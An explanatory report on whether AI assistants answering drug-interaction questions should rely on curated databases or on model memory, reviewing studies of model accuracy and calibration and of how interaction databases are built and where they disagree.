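# Grounding high-stakes factual answers in curated databases rather than model memory

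## Model memory, curated databases and the argument for deferring to them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can answer a factual question from model memory or by consulting a curated database. Model memory is what the assistant's underlying language model can state from training alone. A curated database is a collection of facts that named experts select, rate and update under a stated editorial policy. Grounding means basing an answer on a source consulted when the question is asked. Deference goes further, because the assistant accepts the source's answer even when its own judgement differs or is unsure.

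The choice matters most where a wrong answer can injure someone, as with questions about medicines. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found in a June poll that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day. Hospitals and pharmacies have checked prescriptions against databases of drug interactions for decades, so there is a long record of how well they work in practice.

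### How a language model comes to state facts

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. Nobody enters facts one at a time. If many texts mention that a certain antibiotic raises the level of a certain statin, a network that predicts those texts well must carry the association somewhere in its weights. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as lossy compression, meaning that only some of the information in the text survives in the weights.

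To study how models learn facts, researchers trained small models on invented biographies, so that a model could know a person's birthplace or employer only from its training. The models first learned which values were common overall. Their progress then stalled for a while before they learned which birthplace went with which name. As soon as they had learned facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in training. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, but the experiment suggests why a fluent wrong answer can look just like a right one.

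A model can also fail to recall a fact that is stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When the prompt recreated the passage in which a fact had originally appeared, the strongest models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, could reproduce 95–98% of the facts. Asked ordinary questions, the same models failed on 25–33% of the facts unless they were free to reason at length before answering. To succeed on a fact, a model had to answer four versions of the question correctly, two of them reversed (for example, who played first at this club, rather than where this band first played). Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not state directly. The models had the most trouble with rare facts and reversed questions.

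Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, but two findings concern recall in general. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall scholarly references, found that recall improves with the size of the model and with how often a topic appears in the training data. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that the same fact depends on different weights when the task changes. A developer therefore has no single entry to inspect or correct. Further training can add facts, but Zucchet and colleagues found that it quickly corrupted their models' existing knowledge.

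### What curation adds

A curated database holds the conclusions of people who have already read and judged the evidence. A web search returns documents in order of apparent relevance, and the reader has to reconcile them. A folder of drug labels and journal articles also leaves that work to the reader, since it may contain all the evidence on a question but no conclusion.

Judging the evidence on drug interactions takes work. *Information needs for making clinical recommendations about potential drug-drug interactions*, a study based on interviews and a literature review, lists 56 things that experts want to know before they turn studies into a recommendation. They ask, for instance, whether the participants were healthy volunteers, who may respond differently from patients, and whether the doses were larger than doctors normally prescribe. According to Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues (2021),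 in *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, experts draw on trials, product labels and case reports that may conflict, and each expert weighs them in a somewhat personal way, which is one reason databases disagree.

Hochheiser and colleagues illustrate what the work can yield with tyrosine kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. Some of these drugs need stomach acid to be absorbed, so medicines that suppress acid can weaken them. A general statement about the class would mislead. In their record, imatinib needs no special precautions, nilotinib needs a risk assessment, and bosutinib and dasatinib should be used with an acid suppressant only if the benefit outweighs the risk. A search engine might return a page about any one of these drugs or about the whole class.

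Unlike model recall, a database lookup finds a record by its key, here a pair of drugs, and returns the same record however the user phrases the question. If the editors change the record, every later lookup returns the new version.

### Clarithromycin with simvastatin

A drug interaction is a change in one medicine's effect caused by taking another. The interaction can make the effect strong enough to cause harm or too weak for the treatment to work.

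Simvastatin is a statin, a cholesterol-lowering medicine that people usually take for years. Clarithromycin is an antibiotic that people take for a short course. The body clears simvastatin largely through the liver enzyme CYP3A4. Clarithromycin blocks that enzyme and also blocks OATP1B1, a transporter that carries statins into the liver, so simvastatin builds up in the blood. Mesgarpour, Gouya and colleagues (2015), in *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction*, cite measurements of about a tenfold rise in total exposure to the drug and a seven- to eightfold rise in its peak level.

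High levels of simvastatin can damage muscle. In the worst form, rhabdomyolysis, muscle tissue breaks down and releases myoglobin, a protein that can injure the kidneys. *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, the label approved by the US regulator (FDA) for one brand of the drug, rules out combining simvastatin with such an antibiotic and tells prescribers to suspend simvastatin if a patient cannot avoid the antibiotic. Medsafe (2014), the New Zealand regulator, warned that life-threatening and fatal cases of rhabdomyolysis were still occurring in people who took simvastatin with interacting medicines.

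Most people who take both drugs will nonetheless come to no serious harm. *Statin toxicity from macrolide antibiotic coprescription* (Patel, Shariff and colleagues, 2013) compared statin users over 65 in Ontario who received clarithromycin or the similar erythromycin with those who received azithromycin, a related antibiotic that does not inhibit the enzyme. Hospital admissions for rhabdomyolysis roughly doubled, but the absolute increase was 0.02 percentage points, or one extra case in 5,000 patients. Admissions for acute kidney injury rose by 1.26 percentage points and deaths by 0.25. Nearly three-quarters of the statin users took atorvastatin, whose blood levels clarithromycin raises about fourfold, so the figures may understate the danger of taking clarithromycin with simvastatin.

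Mesgarpour and colleagues found no effect in Austrian insurance records. Among people taking clarithromycin, those who also took a statin that depends on the enzyme were about twice as likely to enter hospital or die within 30 days, but the difference vanished after adjustment for age, diabetes, heart disease and other antibiotics (adjusted risk ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.22). The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Austrian study counted hospital admissions for any reason, and a small number of extra kidney injuries could easily fit inside that interval. The records also didn't show whether doctors had told patients to pause the statin. The rise in drug level is well established, but the chance that it will harm a given person is small and hard to estimate.

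### What one record holds

Hochheiser and colleagues propose ten items for a drug interaction record. Seven are required: the drugs, the clinical consequences, whether those are serious, a short classification of what to do, the mechanism, the factors that raise or lower the risk, and the evidence. The three optional items are a more detailed recommended action, how often patients receive the drugs together, and how often those patients are harmed. They expect editors to enter "unknown" for both frequencies in most cases, so a record will often lack the frequency of harm, which a worried patient would most want to know.

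*Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, by Malone, Horn and colleagues, is such a record for the running example. The table below combines its main points with the FDA label.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Drug pair | Clarithromycin with simvastatin, at any dose |
| Mechanism | Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 and OATP1B1, which slows the clearance of simvastatin |
| Consequence | Muscle damage, including rhabdomyolysis |
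| Severity | "Not recommended" (Malone and colleagues); "contraindicated" (FDA) |
| Evidence | Five cited articles; Hochheiser and colleagues class the support as strong |
| Management | Hold the statin during the antibiotic course, or consider one that does not depend on CYP3A4 |

The same record has less strict advice for atorvastatin. Severe muscle damage seems unlikely at low doses, so the advice is to reduce the dose to 20 mg a day or less and watch for side effects.

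Databases rate the severity of drug interactions on different kinds of scale. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) describes several. The British National Formulary (BNF), the standard UK reference, grades the possible harm, and its top level, "severe", covers results that may threaten life or do permanent damage. Lexicomp, a commercial database, grades the response needed. *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility* (Pinkoh, Rodsiri and Wainipitapong, 2023) lists its grades: A for no known interaction, B for no action needed, C for monitoring, D for considering a change of therapy and X for avoiding the combination. Severity is separate from the strength of the evidence, which in the BNF can be a formal study, a few case reports or theory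 alone, so an interaction may be rated severe on weak evidence.

### From a list of medicines to a warning

An interaction checker is software that looks up a list of medicines in a database of drug interactions and returns warnings. Hospitals often build one into their prescribing systems, and an assistant can use one through a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. The check runs in four steps.

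First, the software matches each name to a standard code, since the same medicine goes by many names. For example, it has to map Zocor to simvastatin. Common coding systems are RxNorm, a US vocabulary of drug names, and the international ATC classification. The software also has to split combination products into their ingredients. *Enabling Complex Queries to Drug Information Sources through Functional Composition* gives the example of a tablet that contains two antibacterial drugs, sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim. The software finds both ingredients from the tablet's code, then retrieves 14 interacting drugs for one and 11 for the other. Some names are too vague to match. Kontsioti and colleagues could not map the general entry "insulins" and had to drop the pairs that contained it.

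Next, the software looks up every pair of drugs on the list. A list of n drugs makes n(n−1)/2 pairs, so five drugs make 10 pairs and ten drugs make 45. Some systems narrow the search at this point. *OntoPharma*, a hospital decision support system, counts an interaction only if the patient takes both drugs over the same period, and it ignores medicines taken only "as needed".

The third step filters the results by severity. *Detection of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions for Outpatients across Hospitals* describes a teaching hospital in Taipei where the committee in charge of the checker excluded most mild interactions to avoid too many alerts. Finally, the software displays the remaining interactions, typically with the severity, the mechanism and a suggestion. For a patient on simvastatin who needs clarithromycin, the warning should advise pausing the statin.

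When DrugBank, a large drug database, has no entry for a pair of drugs, its checker returns "No interactions found" with a warning that this does not prove there are none, according to *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients*.

### Counting hits and misses

Four terms describe how well a checker performs. As a hypothetical example, suppose it examines 1,000 drug pairs in real patients and 20 of those pairs pose a real problem.

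| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No warning | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real problems that the checker flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged: 882 of 980, also 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of warnings that point to a real problem: 18 of 116, or about 16%.
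- An **override** is a clinician's decision to go ahead despite a warning.

The two real problems in the "No warning" row are missed warnings, and the 98 harmless pairs that set off a warning are false alerts. Because real problems are rare in this example, most alerts are false even though the checker is right nine times out of ten on both real problems and harmless pairs. A high override rate can therefore mean that clinicians are careless, or that they are correctly dismissing warnings that don't help their patients.

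### The argument in six premises

The argument for deferring to a database is that experts have checked it, while nobody has checked the contents of a model's memory. This argument rests on six premises.

1. Memory is unreliable on the question.
2. The database holds the right answer.
3. The check reaches that answer.
4. The warning applies to this patient.
5. The assistant reports it faithfully.
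6. The person acts well on it.

Suppose a woman who takes Zocor asks an assistant about her new prescription for clarithromycin. The model may already remember such a well-known pair accurately, so the lookup would gain little (premise 1). If the database's editors have omitted the pair or rated it wrongly, an assistant that defers to them will repeat their error (premise 2). The record may be correct, but the software may not find it because it doesn't recognise the brand name or because she forgot to mention the statin (premise 3). Her doctor may have already told her to pause the statin, in which case she needs to do nothing more in response to a correct warning (premise 4).

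Faithful reporting needs a separate premise because a model given a source does not always follow it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had learned, for example about the capitals of countries. Larger models tended to favour their memory, and rewording the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. Questions about capitals are very different from questions about prescriptions, but the same conflict can arise whenever a record and a model's memory differ. Even if the model reports the record faithfully, the woman may stop the antibiotic instead of pausing the statin as advised, leaving an infection untreated (6).

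The argument depends on all six premises. If the first fails, there is no reason to prefer the database, however good it is. If any of the others fails, a better source does not lead to a better outcome for the person asking. Small failure rates also compound: if each of the last five premises held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The real rates would have to be measured, and they need not be equal or independent.

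When a check for interactions returns nothing, the assistant has no warning to apply to the patient and can report only that it found none. Any reassurance then depends almost wholly on the second and third premises, that the database would have contained the interaction if it mattered and that the check would have found it.

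## How reliable language models are from memory

Looking up a drug interaction is worthwhile only if the model might otherwise get it wrong. There are theoretical reasons to expect models to make errors on rarely discussed pairs of drugs, and a growing number of studies have measured how often they do.

### Why rare facts go wrong

A model can often give the plural of a word that was rare in its training data because most plurals follow a rule, but it has no rule for working out a stranger's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call such facts arbitrary and prove a lower limit on how often a model that has completed only its first stage of training will state them wrongly.

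The limit depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument borrows Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to meet plenty of new ones, and a text that mentions many birthdays only once probably leaves out many others. For a missing birthday, the model has learned only what dates look like, so it produces a plausible one. In simplified form:

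error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Miscalibration here is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it favours and their frequency in the training text. The first stage of training keeps this gap small because a large gap would make the model worse at prediction. The limit holds even if the training text contains no errors.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which found no statistical reason to expect errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. In experiments from the same year, Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that models answered questions more accurately when more of their training documents covered the subject (summarised in Rayeed, Stewart and Ma's *LABEL*, 2026).

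Drug interactions are less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that has learned that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme CYP3A4, and that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, can infer the danger of combining the two drugs without having read about the pair. But such rules can't answer many questions about interactions. The advice on combining acid suppressants with tyrosine kinase inhibitors differs from one kinase inhibitor to the next, and a severity rating is an editorial decision that pharmacology alone doesn't settle. A thousand medicines also make 499,500 pairs, most of which few texts discuss. The limit is too weak to be useful when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether two drugs interact, so it helps to explain errors on rare pairs but can't predict their rate.

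Ordinary writing also covers a drug's contraindications, the conditions that make it unsafe to take, less fully than its uses. Rayeed and colleagues checked how often various texts mentioned the uses and contraindications of 574 drugs. Wikipedia mentioned 20% of the uses and 10% of the contraindications. Official FDA labels, which they found for 472 of the drugs, mentioned about 24% and 23%. The researchers then asked five versions of Qwen2.5, a family of small open models, to pick the right disease from five options. From the smallest version to the largest, accuracy on uses rose from 32% to 50%, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The questions did not cover interactions between drugs. The link between the models' accuracy and their training text is only a correlation, since the developer has not released that text.

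Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

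"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each mistake. A correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns zero, so a model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty for each mistake is nine points.

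Kalai and colleagues also argue that such errors are avoidable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent an answer.

### A test of 750 scenarios

In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B identified drug interactions from memory. All three models were small or old by late 2026. The researchers used ratings from Lexidrug (formerly Lexicomp) to build 750 scenarios, 250 in each of three formats, and three pharmacists independently reviewed each one. They ran every prompt nine times.

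| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma-27B | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a proposed severity rating for a pair is right | 50% | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| Say which of two drugs interacts with a third | 50% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Find the interacting pair among four to six drugs | 7–17% | 71% | 80% | 69% |

In the first task, the researchers presented each pair once with its correct rating and once with a wrong one. This was harder than noticing an interaction because a model had to know the rating itself, and MedGemma did no better than chance. LLaMA3's result on the second task is doubtful because it falls outside its published confidence interval (93–98%).

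The third task comes closest to what a patient or doctor would ask, but it was easier than real life. Every list contained exactly one interacting pair and the prompt instructed the model to find it, so the test could not measure false alerts. The models still missed 20–26% of the pairs that Lexidrug lists as combinations to avoid, according to the results table (24–30% according to the discussion). Interactions that models failed to identify included alteplase, which dissolves clots, with the blood thinner enoxaparin, a combination that can cause bleeding. They also included the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim with spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. On interactions that call only for monitoring, accuracy fell to 58–74%.

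Blotske and colleagues also report self-consistency, which for single pairs was the share of questions that a model got right in all nine runs. The scores were 31–43%. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model's answers varied, because giving the same wrong answer nine times also lowers it. On the questions that a model did not get right every time, the published figures imply that it was right in only about 28–33% of runs, while random guessing between two options would give about 50%. The models must therefore have given the wrong answer more often than the right one on many questions.

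### What newer models get right and wrong

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, finds far more drug interactions. Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, gave the free version 40 invented anaesthesia cases, twice each, and compared the replies with Lexicomp. In 76 of 80 replies (95%), GPT-5 identified the interactions and gave suitable advice. The other four left something out, such as the antidepressant fluoxetine's effect on how the body breaks down methadone. Every case contained an interaction, so this study could not measure false alerts either. The paper does not report whether the chatbot could search the web.

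*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025) tested five models on 500 simulated patients who had just had a wisdom tooth removed, using the agreed judgement of three surgeons as the standard. The published rates imply that 50 cases called for a change of treatment and the other 450 did not.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42% |
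| GPT-5 | 98% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 18% | 100% |

GPT-5 caught 49 of the 50 cases in which a patient's treatment needed changing, but it also raised about 195 false warnings, so only one warning in five was correct. DeepSeek-Chat had the highest overall accuracy, 92%, but it missed 41 of the 50 cases, and a program that never gave a warning would have scored 90%.

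The same tendency to over-warn appeared with real patients' medication lists. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on the lists of 101 intensive care patients, who were taking eight drugs on average. The researchers asked it to report only interactions that call for changing the therapy or avoiding the combination, then checked its answers against UpToDate's interaction checker, which uses the same A-to-X scale as Lexicomp. Of GPT-5's 726 alerts, UpToDate rated 80 (11%) as that serious and 297 as milder, and it listed no interaction for the other 349.

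GPT-5 also missed 25 of the interactions for which UpToDate advises considering a change of therapy and found 59, a much worse result than in the invented cases. The study's headline sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 52% measure whether GPT-5 and UpToDate chose the same one of the two top grades, not whether GPT-5 found the interaction.

Tests from spring 2026 suggest that the form of the question now matters a great deal. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, Isleyen and Aydemir (2026) asked three chatbots 36 pharmacology questions from oral surgery, with browsing switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 14.8 out of 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.2 and ChatGPT 5.3 12.9. Only about seven questions concerned drug interactions.

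Open-ended reviews of whole medication lists went much worse. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients* tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 50 invented kidney patients, each taking 8–12 medicines and with at least two hidden problems. Each model omitted between 22% and 48% of the safety-critical points. Across all five, the models detected only a third of the drug combinations that can raise potassium too far. Hallucination rates ranged from zero for GPT-5.4 to 54% for DeepSeek R1, and the hallucinations included nonexistent dose limits and guidelines.

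Omissions also dominate in medical advice more generally. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) drew 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. In the 2026 version of the study, the advice of 20 language models and four clinical search tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The search tools, which consult medical literature before answering, had the lowest rates, so the 2.9% figure doesn't describe a model working from memory. When the researchers added details that should have made no difference to the advice, every model did worse.

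The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. In a randomised trial by the same team, 101 physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but their plans still scored below those of leading models alone.

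The gap has therefore narrowed most for direct questions about a short list of drugs. Earlier models missed a fifth or more of the interactions in such lists and later ones missed very few, although the studies used different cases, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Progress is less clear on long lists from real patients and on reviews where the model has to pick out what matters without being told. Developers have since replaced even the models tested in spring 2026, so current ones may do better.

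### When the database is also the answer key

Blotske and colleagues write that conventional software has "100% performance" at identifying drug interactions. Their answer key came from Lexidrug, so software that runs on Lexidrug would almost inevitably get that score. Most tests of this kind treat one database as correct, but databases often disagree, so a model can lose marks for an answer that another database supports.

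Suppose a database and a model each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their errors independently. They will agree when both are right (81% of questions) or both are wrong (1%), so the model will score 82% when graded against the database, even though the two are equally accurate. A perfect model would score 90%.

This problem makes Ceylan and colleagues' 349 unlisted alerts hard to interpret. Some may be made up, while others may be interactions that another database lists. The study did not check whether other databases list them. The researchers also chose not to count deliberate combinations of similar drugs, such as two blood pressure medicines, as interactions. If GPT-5 warned about those, its alerts would look unfounded even though they were only unhelpful.

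Scoring against a database can also overstate a model's accuracy. If the model learned from texts that repeat a mistake in the database, its wrong answer will match the database and count as correct.

Using experts as the standard only partly helps. The oral surgeons could consult three reference works, and where these disagreed they took the most serious rating. A model that followed a source with a milder rating would therefore be marked as under-warning because of a rule it had not been given. Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* by using 20 published reports of patients in whom doctors had diagnosed an interaction. GPT-4o did best of the four models they tested.

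One report described a boy whose face flushed after he received an antibiotic, ceftriaxone, because he had earlier taken a steroid syrup that contained alcohol. The older ChatGPT-3.5 attributed the flushing to an infection and suggested an allergy to the antibiotic as a secondary cause. The boy's first doctors had also diagnosed an allergy. Case reports describe actual patients, but doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and 20 reports are too few to establish an error rate.

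Studies that use a database as the answer key can show how often a model departs from it, but showing that the database is more accurate than the model requires evidence about the database itself. The model omissions found in the kidney and NOHARM studies are better evidence against relying on memory, because specialists set the standard for each case.

### Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

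Unreliable memory would matter less if models were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. An assistant could then answer questions directly when its confidence is high and look up the rest.

Calibration can get worse in the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements that OpenAI made on GPT-4 with multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were correct after the first stage of training, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses. Chatbot users normally don't see these internal probabilities.

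*ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark for predicting drug interactions, tested stated confidence more directly by asking two commercial models how likely each of 3,838 drug pairs was to interact. GPT-4o rated an interacting pair above a non-interacting one about 71% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 75%, compared with 50% by chance. The stated probabilities therefore carry some information, but not enough to rely on. When Claude put the probability of an interaction above one half, it was right 89% of the time, but it did so for only 27% of the interacting pairs. The published figures imply that, by the benchmark's labels, about 43% of the pairs it rated as unlikely to interact did interact.

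Declining to answer is another way for a model to express doubt. Rayeed and colleagues repeated their test with harder options and added "Not enough information to tell" as a choice. Two of the four models used this choice in a partly sensible way. Granite-3.1-8B declined 68% of the questions about dangers and only 13% of those about uses, which fits its weaker knowledge of dangers. But when it did answer questions about dangers, it was right only about 39% of the time. OLMo-2-7B seldom declined and got 64% of the questions about dangers wrong.

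Asking the same question several times can expose some guesses, because invented answers often vary, but it would not have caught the errors that Blotske's models repeated from run to run. An assistant that consulted a database only when it was unsure would leave such errors uncorrected. With Claude's ratings in *ColdDDI*, it would have skipped the lookup for many pairs it wrongly considered safe.

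## What interaction databases contain and what they leave out

Looking up every pair would catch the errors a model makes with confidence, but only if the database has the right answer. That depends on its editors, who decide which interactions to list and how severe to rate each one. Editors who start from much the same evidence produce very different lists.

### How editors build an entry

Most entries start from a drug's label. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker studies how it interacts with other drugs and proposes wording for the label, which the regulator then reviews. *Enhancing the Accessibility and Utility of Drug Interaction Information* (Harrison, Sheehan and colleagues, 2021) summarises two meetings where clinicians, researchers and database publishers discussed these labels with the FDA. Publishers combine the label with journal articles and treatment guidelines. Labels leave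 a lot unclear, since some only advise using a combination "with caution" and the labels of two interacting drugs can contradict each other. Where the label leaves the danger or the right response unclear, publishers may add their own assessment, which depends on their internal policies and experts.

Drug makers cannot test every pair of drugs, so database editors have to extend results to pairs that nobody has studied. *A practical assessment protocol for clinically relevant P-glycoprotein-mediated drug-drug interactions* (Bogaard, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Dutch team does this for P-glycoprotein, a protein in the gut wall that limits the absorption of many drugs by pumping them back out. Two pharmacists search the literature, grade the studies and sort drugs into those that block the pump, those that boost it and those it carries. A panel of eleven prescribers, pharmacists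 and drug assessors then decides by consensus which combinations need a warning.

The team normally ignores an interaction that leaves total exposure to a drug between 80% and 125% of its usual level. It is more cautious about drugs with little room for error, such as those whose toxic dose is no more than twice the effective dose. Unless studies have ruled out a relevant effect, the database usually warns about combining such a drug with any established blocker or booster of the pump, even one that nobody has tested with it. For less risky drugs, the team wants evidence of a relevant effect before it warns about a blocker.

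Deciding which interactions to list still requires much judgement. For example, the heart drug quinidine doubles the body's exposure to fexofenadine, an allergy medicine. The team provisionally concludes that the pair needs no warning, because the higher levels still fall within the range seen in well-controlled trials. Editors with a different rule could reasonably list the pair.

According to Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy*, Micromedex, a commercial US database, includes interactions based on a human study with at least six participants or on case reports that score as "probable" on a standard scale. It also includes contraindicated combinations and certain additive effects, such as those of two drugs that both slow breathing. Its editors reject interactions supported only by animal or test-tube data. They also leave out negative results, so a user can't tell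 whether a missing pair was tested and cleared or never studied.

The BNF relies more on other people's advice. According to Pharmaceutical Press' *About BNF + BNFC*, one writer drafts the text, another checks the draft, its sources and the search behind it, and a third editor approves it. The BNF's advice usually summarises a label, a guideline or a regulator's statement. The editors write their own advice only when these sources are missing or unclear, and they turn to expert opinion if they can't find an answer in the literature either.

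Editors must also decide whether a warning about one drug should cover its whole class. Labels often name a class without listing its members. Harrison and colleagues give the example of "anticholinergic drugs". The term can mean only drugs whose main action is to block the chemical messenger acetylcholine, or it can also include antipsychotics that block it as a side effect. The broader reading adds many more drug pairs to a database.

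There is no standard procedure for rating severity either. In Relias Media's early report *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions*, the researcher Malone explains that editors often have to judge severity from little or no information. Micromedex's evidence ratings suggest that this is still common. Kontsioti and colleagues found that Micromedex rated only 9% of its interactions as established by controlled studies, and another 71% as strongly documented but lacking well-controlled studies.

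### How little the lists overlap

Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017) compared First Databank, Micromedex and Multum, which supply interaction data for prescribing software, in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*. They counted pairs of "clinical drugs", meaning products of a particular strength and form, so one pair of ingredients can account for many of these pairs. First Databank contained 1.6 million pairs, Micromedex 4.5 million and Multum 4.8 million. Together they contained 8.6 million different pairs, of which 79% appeared in only one database and 5% in all three.

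Part of the mismatch is due to size. First Databank's pairs make up only 19% of the combined total, so the three databases could have had at most 19% of pairs in common. But only about a quarter of First Databank's pairs appeared in both of the larger databases, so those databases did not just add pairs to First Databank's list.

The researchers also ran the databases on a set of prescriptions. First Databank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145, so the choice of database alone could change the number of alerts almost sixfold.

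Kontsioti and colleagues compared ingredients instead of products and got nearly the same result. They combined the BNF, Micromedex and France's official Thesaurus into a list of 121,351 pairs. Of these, 78% appeared in only one source and 5.7% in all three.

Many of the differences arise because the sources cover different drugs. The BNF and the Thesaurus cover medicines licensed in Britain and France, about 1,000 each in this comparison, while Micromedex covers nearly 2,000. British editors have little reason to list interactions with a drug that British doctors can't prescribe. Kontsioti and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only the 690 drugs that had interactions in all three sources. All 6,970 shared pairs remained, since they involved only those drugs, but the total fell to 44,719, which raised the shared portion to 15.6%. Even so, 56% of the remaining pairs appeared in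 only one source.

The BNF alone contributed a third of these remaining pairs, probably because of how it handles additive effects. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS) explains that the BNF has tables of medicines that share an effect, such as lowering blood pressure, and lists the resulting interactions without rating their severity or evidence. A table of 100 such drugs would produce 4,950 pairs. In the comparison, 65% of the BNF's pairs had no known severity.

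Other researchers have compared databases using particular drugs or patients. Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, looked up six drugs that prevent blood clots in three databases popular in Switzerland, including Lexicomp's interaction checker, Lexi-Interact. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2022) checked the medicines that patients with the disease were taking. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. These studies found somewhat more overlap than the comparisons of whole databases, but most drug pairs still appeared in only one source.

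| Study | Databases | Different pairs | In all three | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | First Databank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million (products) | 5% | 79% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, all drugs | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 5.7% | 78% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, shared drugs only | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 44,719 | 15.6% | 56% |
| Coumau and colleagues | Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 13.2% | 64% |
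| *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 18.9% | 53% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 9.4% | 70% |

### The same pair with different ratings

Databases often give the same drug pair different severity ratings. Shareef and colleagues found 107 pairs that appeared in all three databases they studied. Micromedex rated 61% of them as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. All three rated only ten pairs as major. For the statin atorvastatin with the anticoagulant dabigatran, Micromedex advised avoiding the combination, while the other two rated the interaction as minor and advised no action.

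Some of this disagreement comes from how the databases define their ratings. Micromedex calls an interaction major if it may threaten life or may require treatment to prevent serious harm. Lexicomp grades the response needed. The researchers had to convert each system to a common scale. The combination of the painkiller celecoxib and the anticoagulant rivaroxaban was major in Micromedex and Drugs.com but moderate in Lexicomp, although all three advised monitoring the patient.

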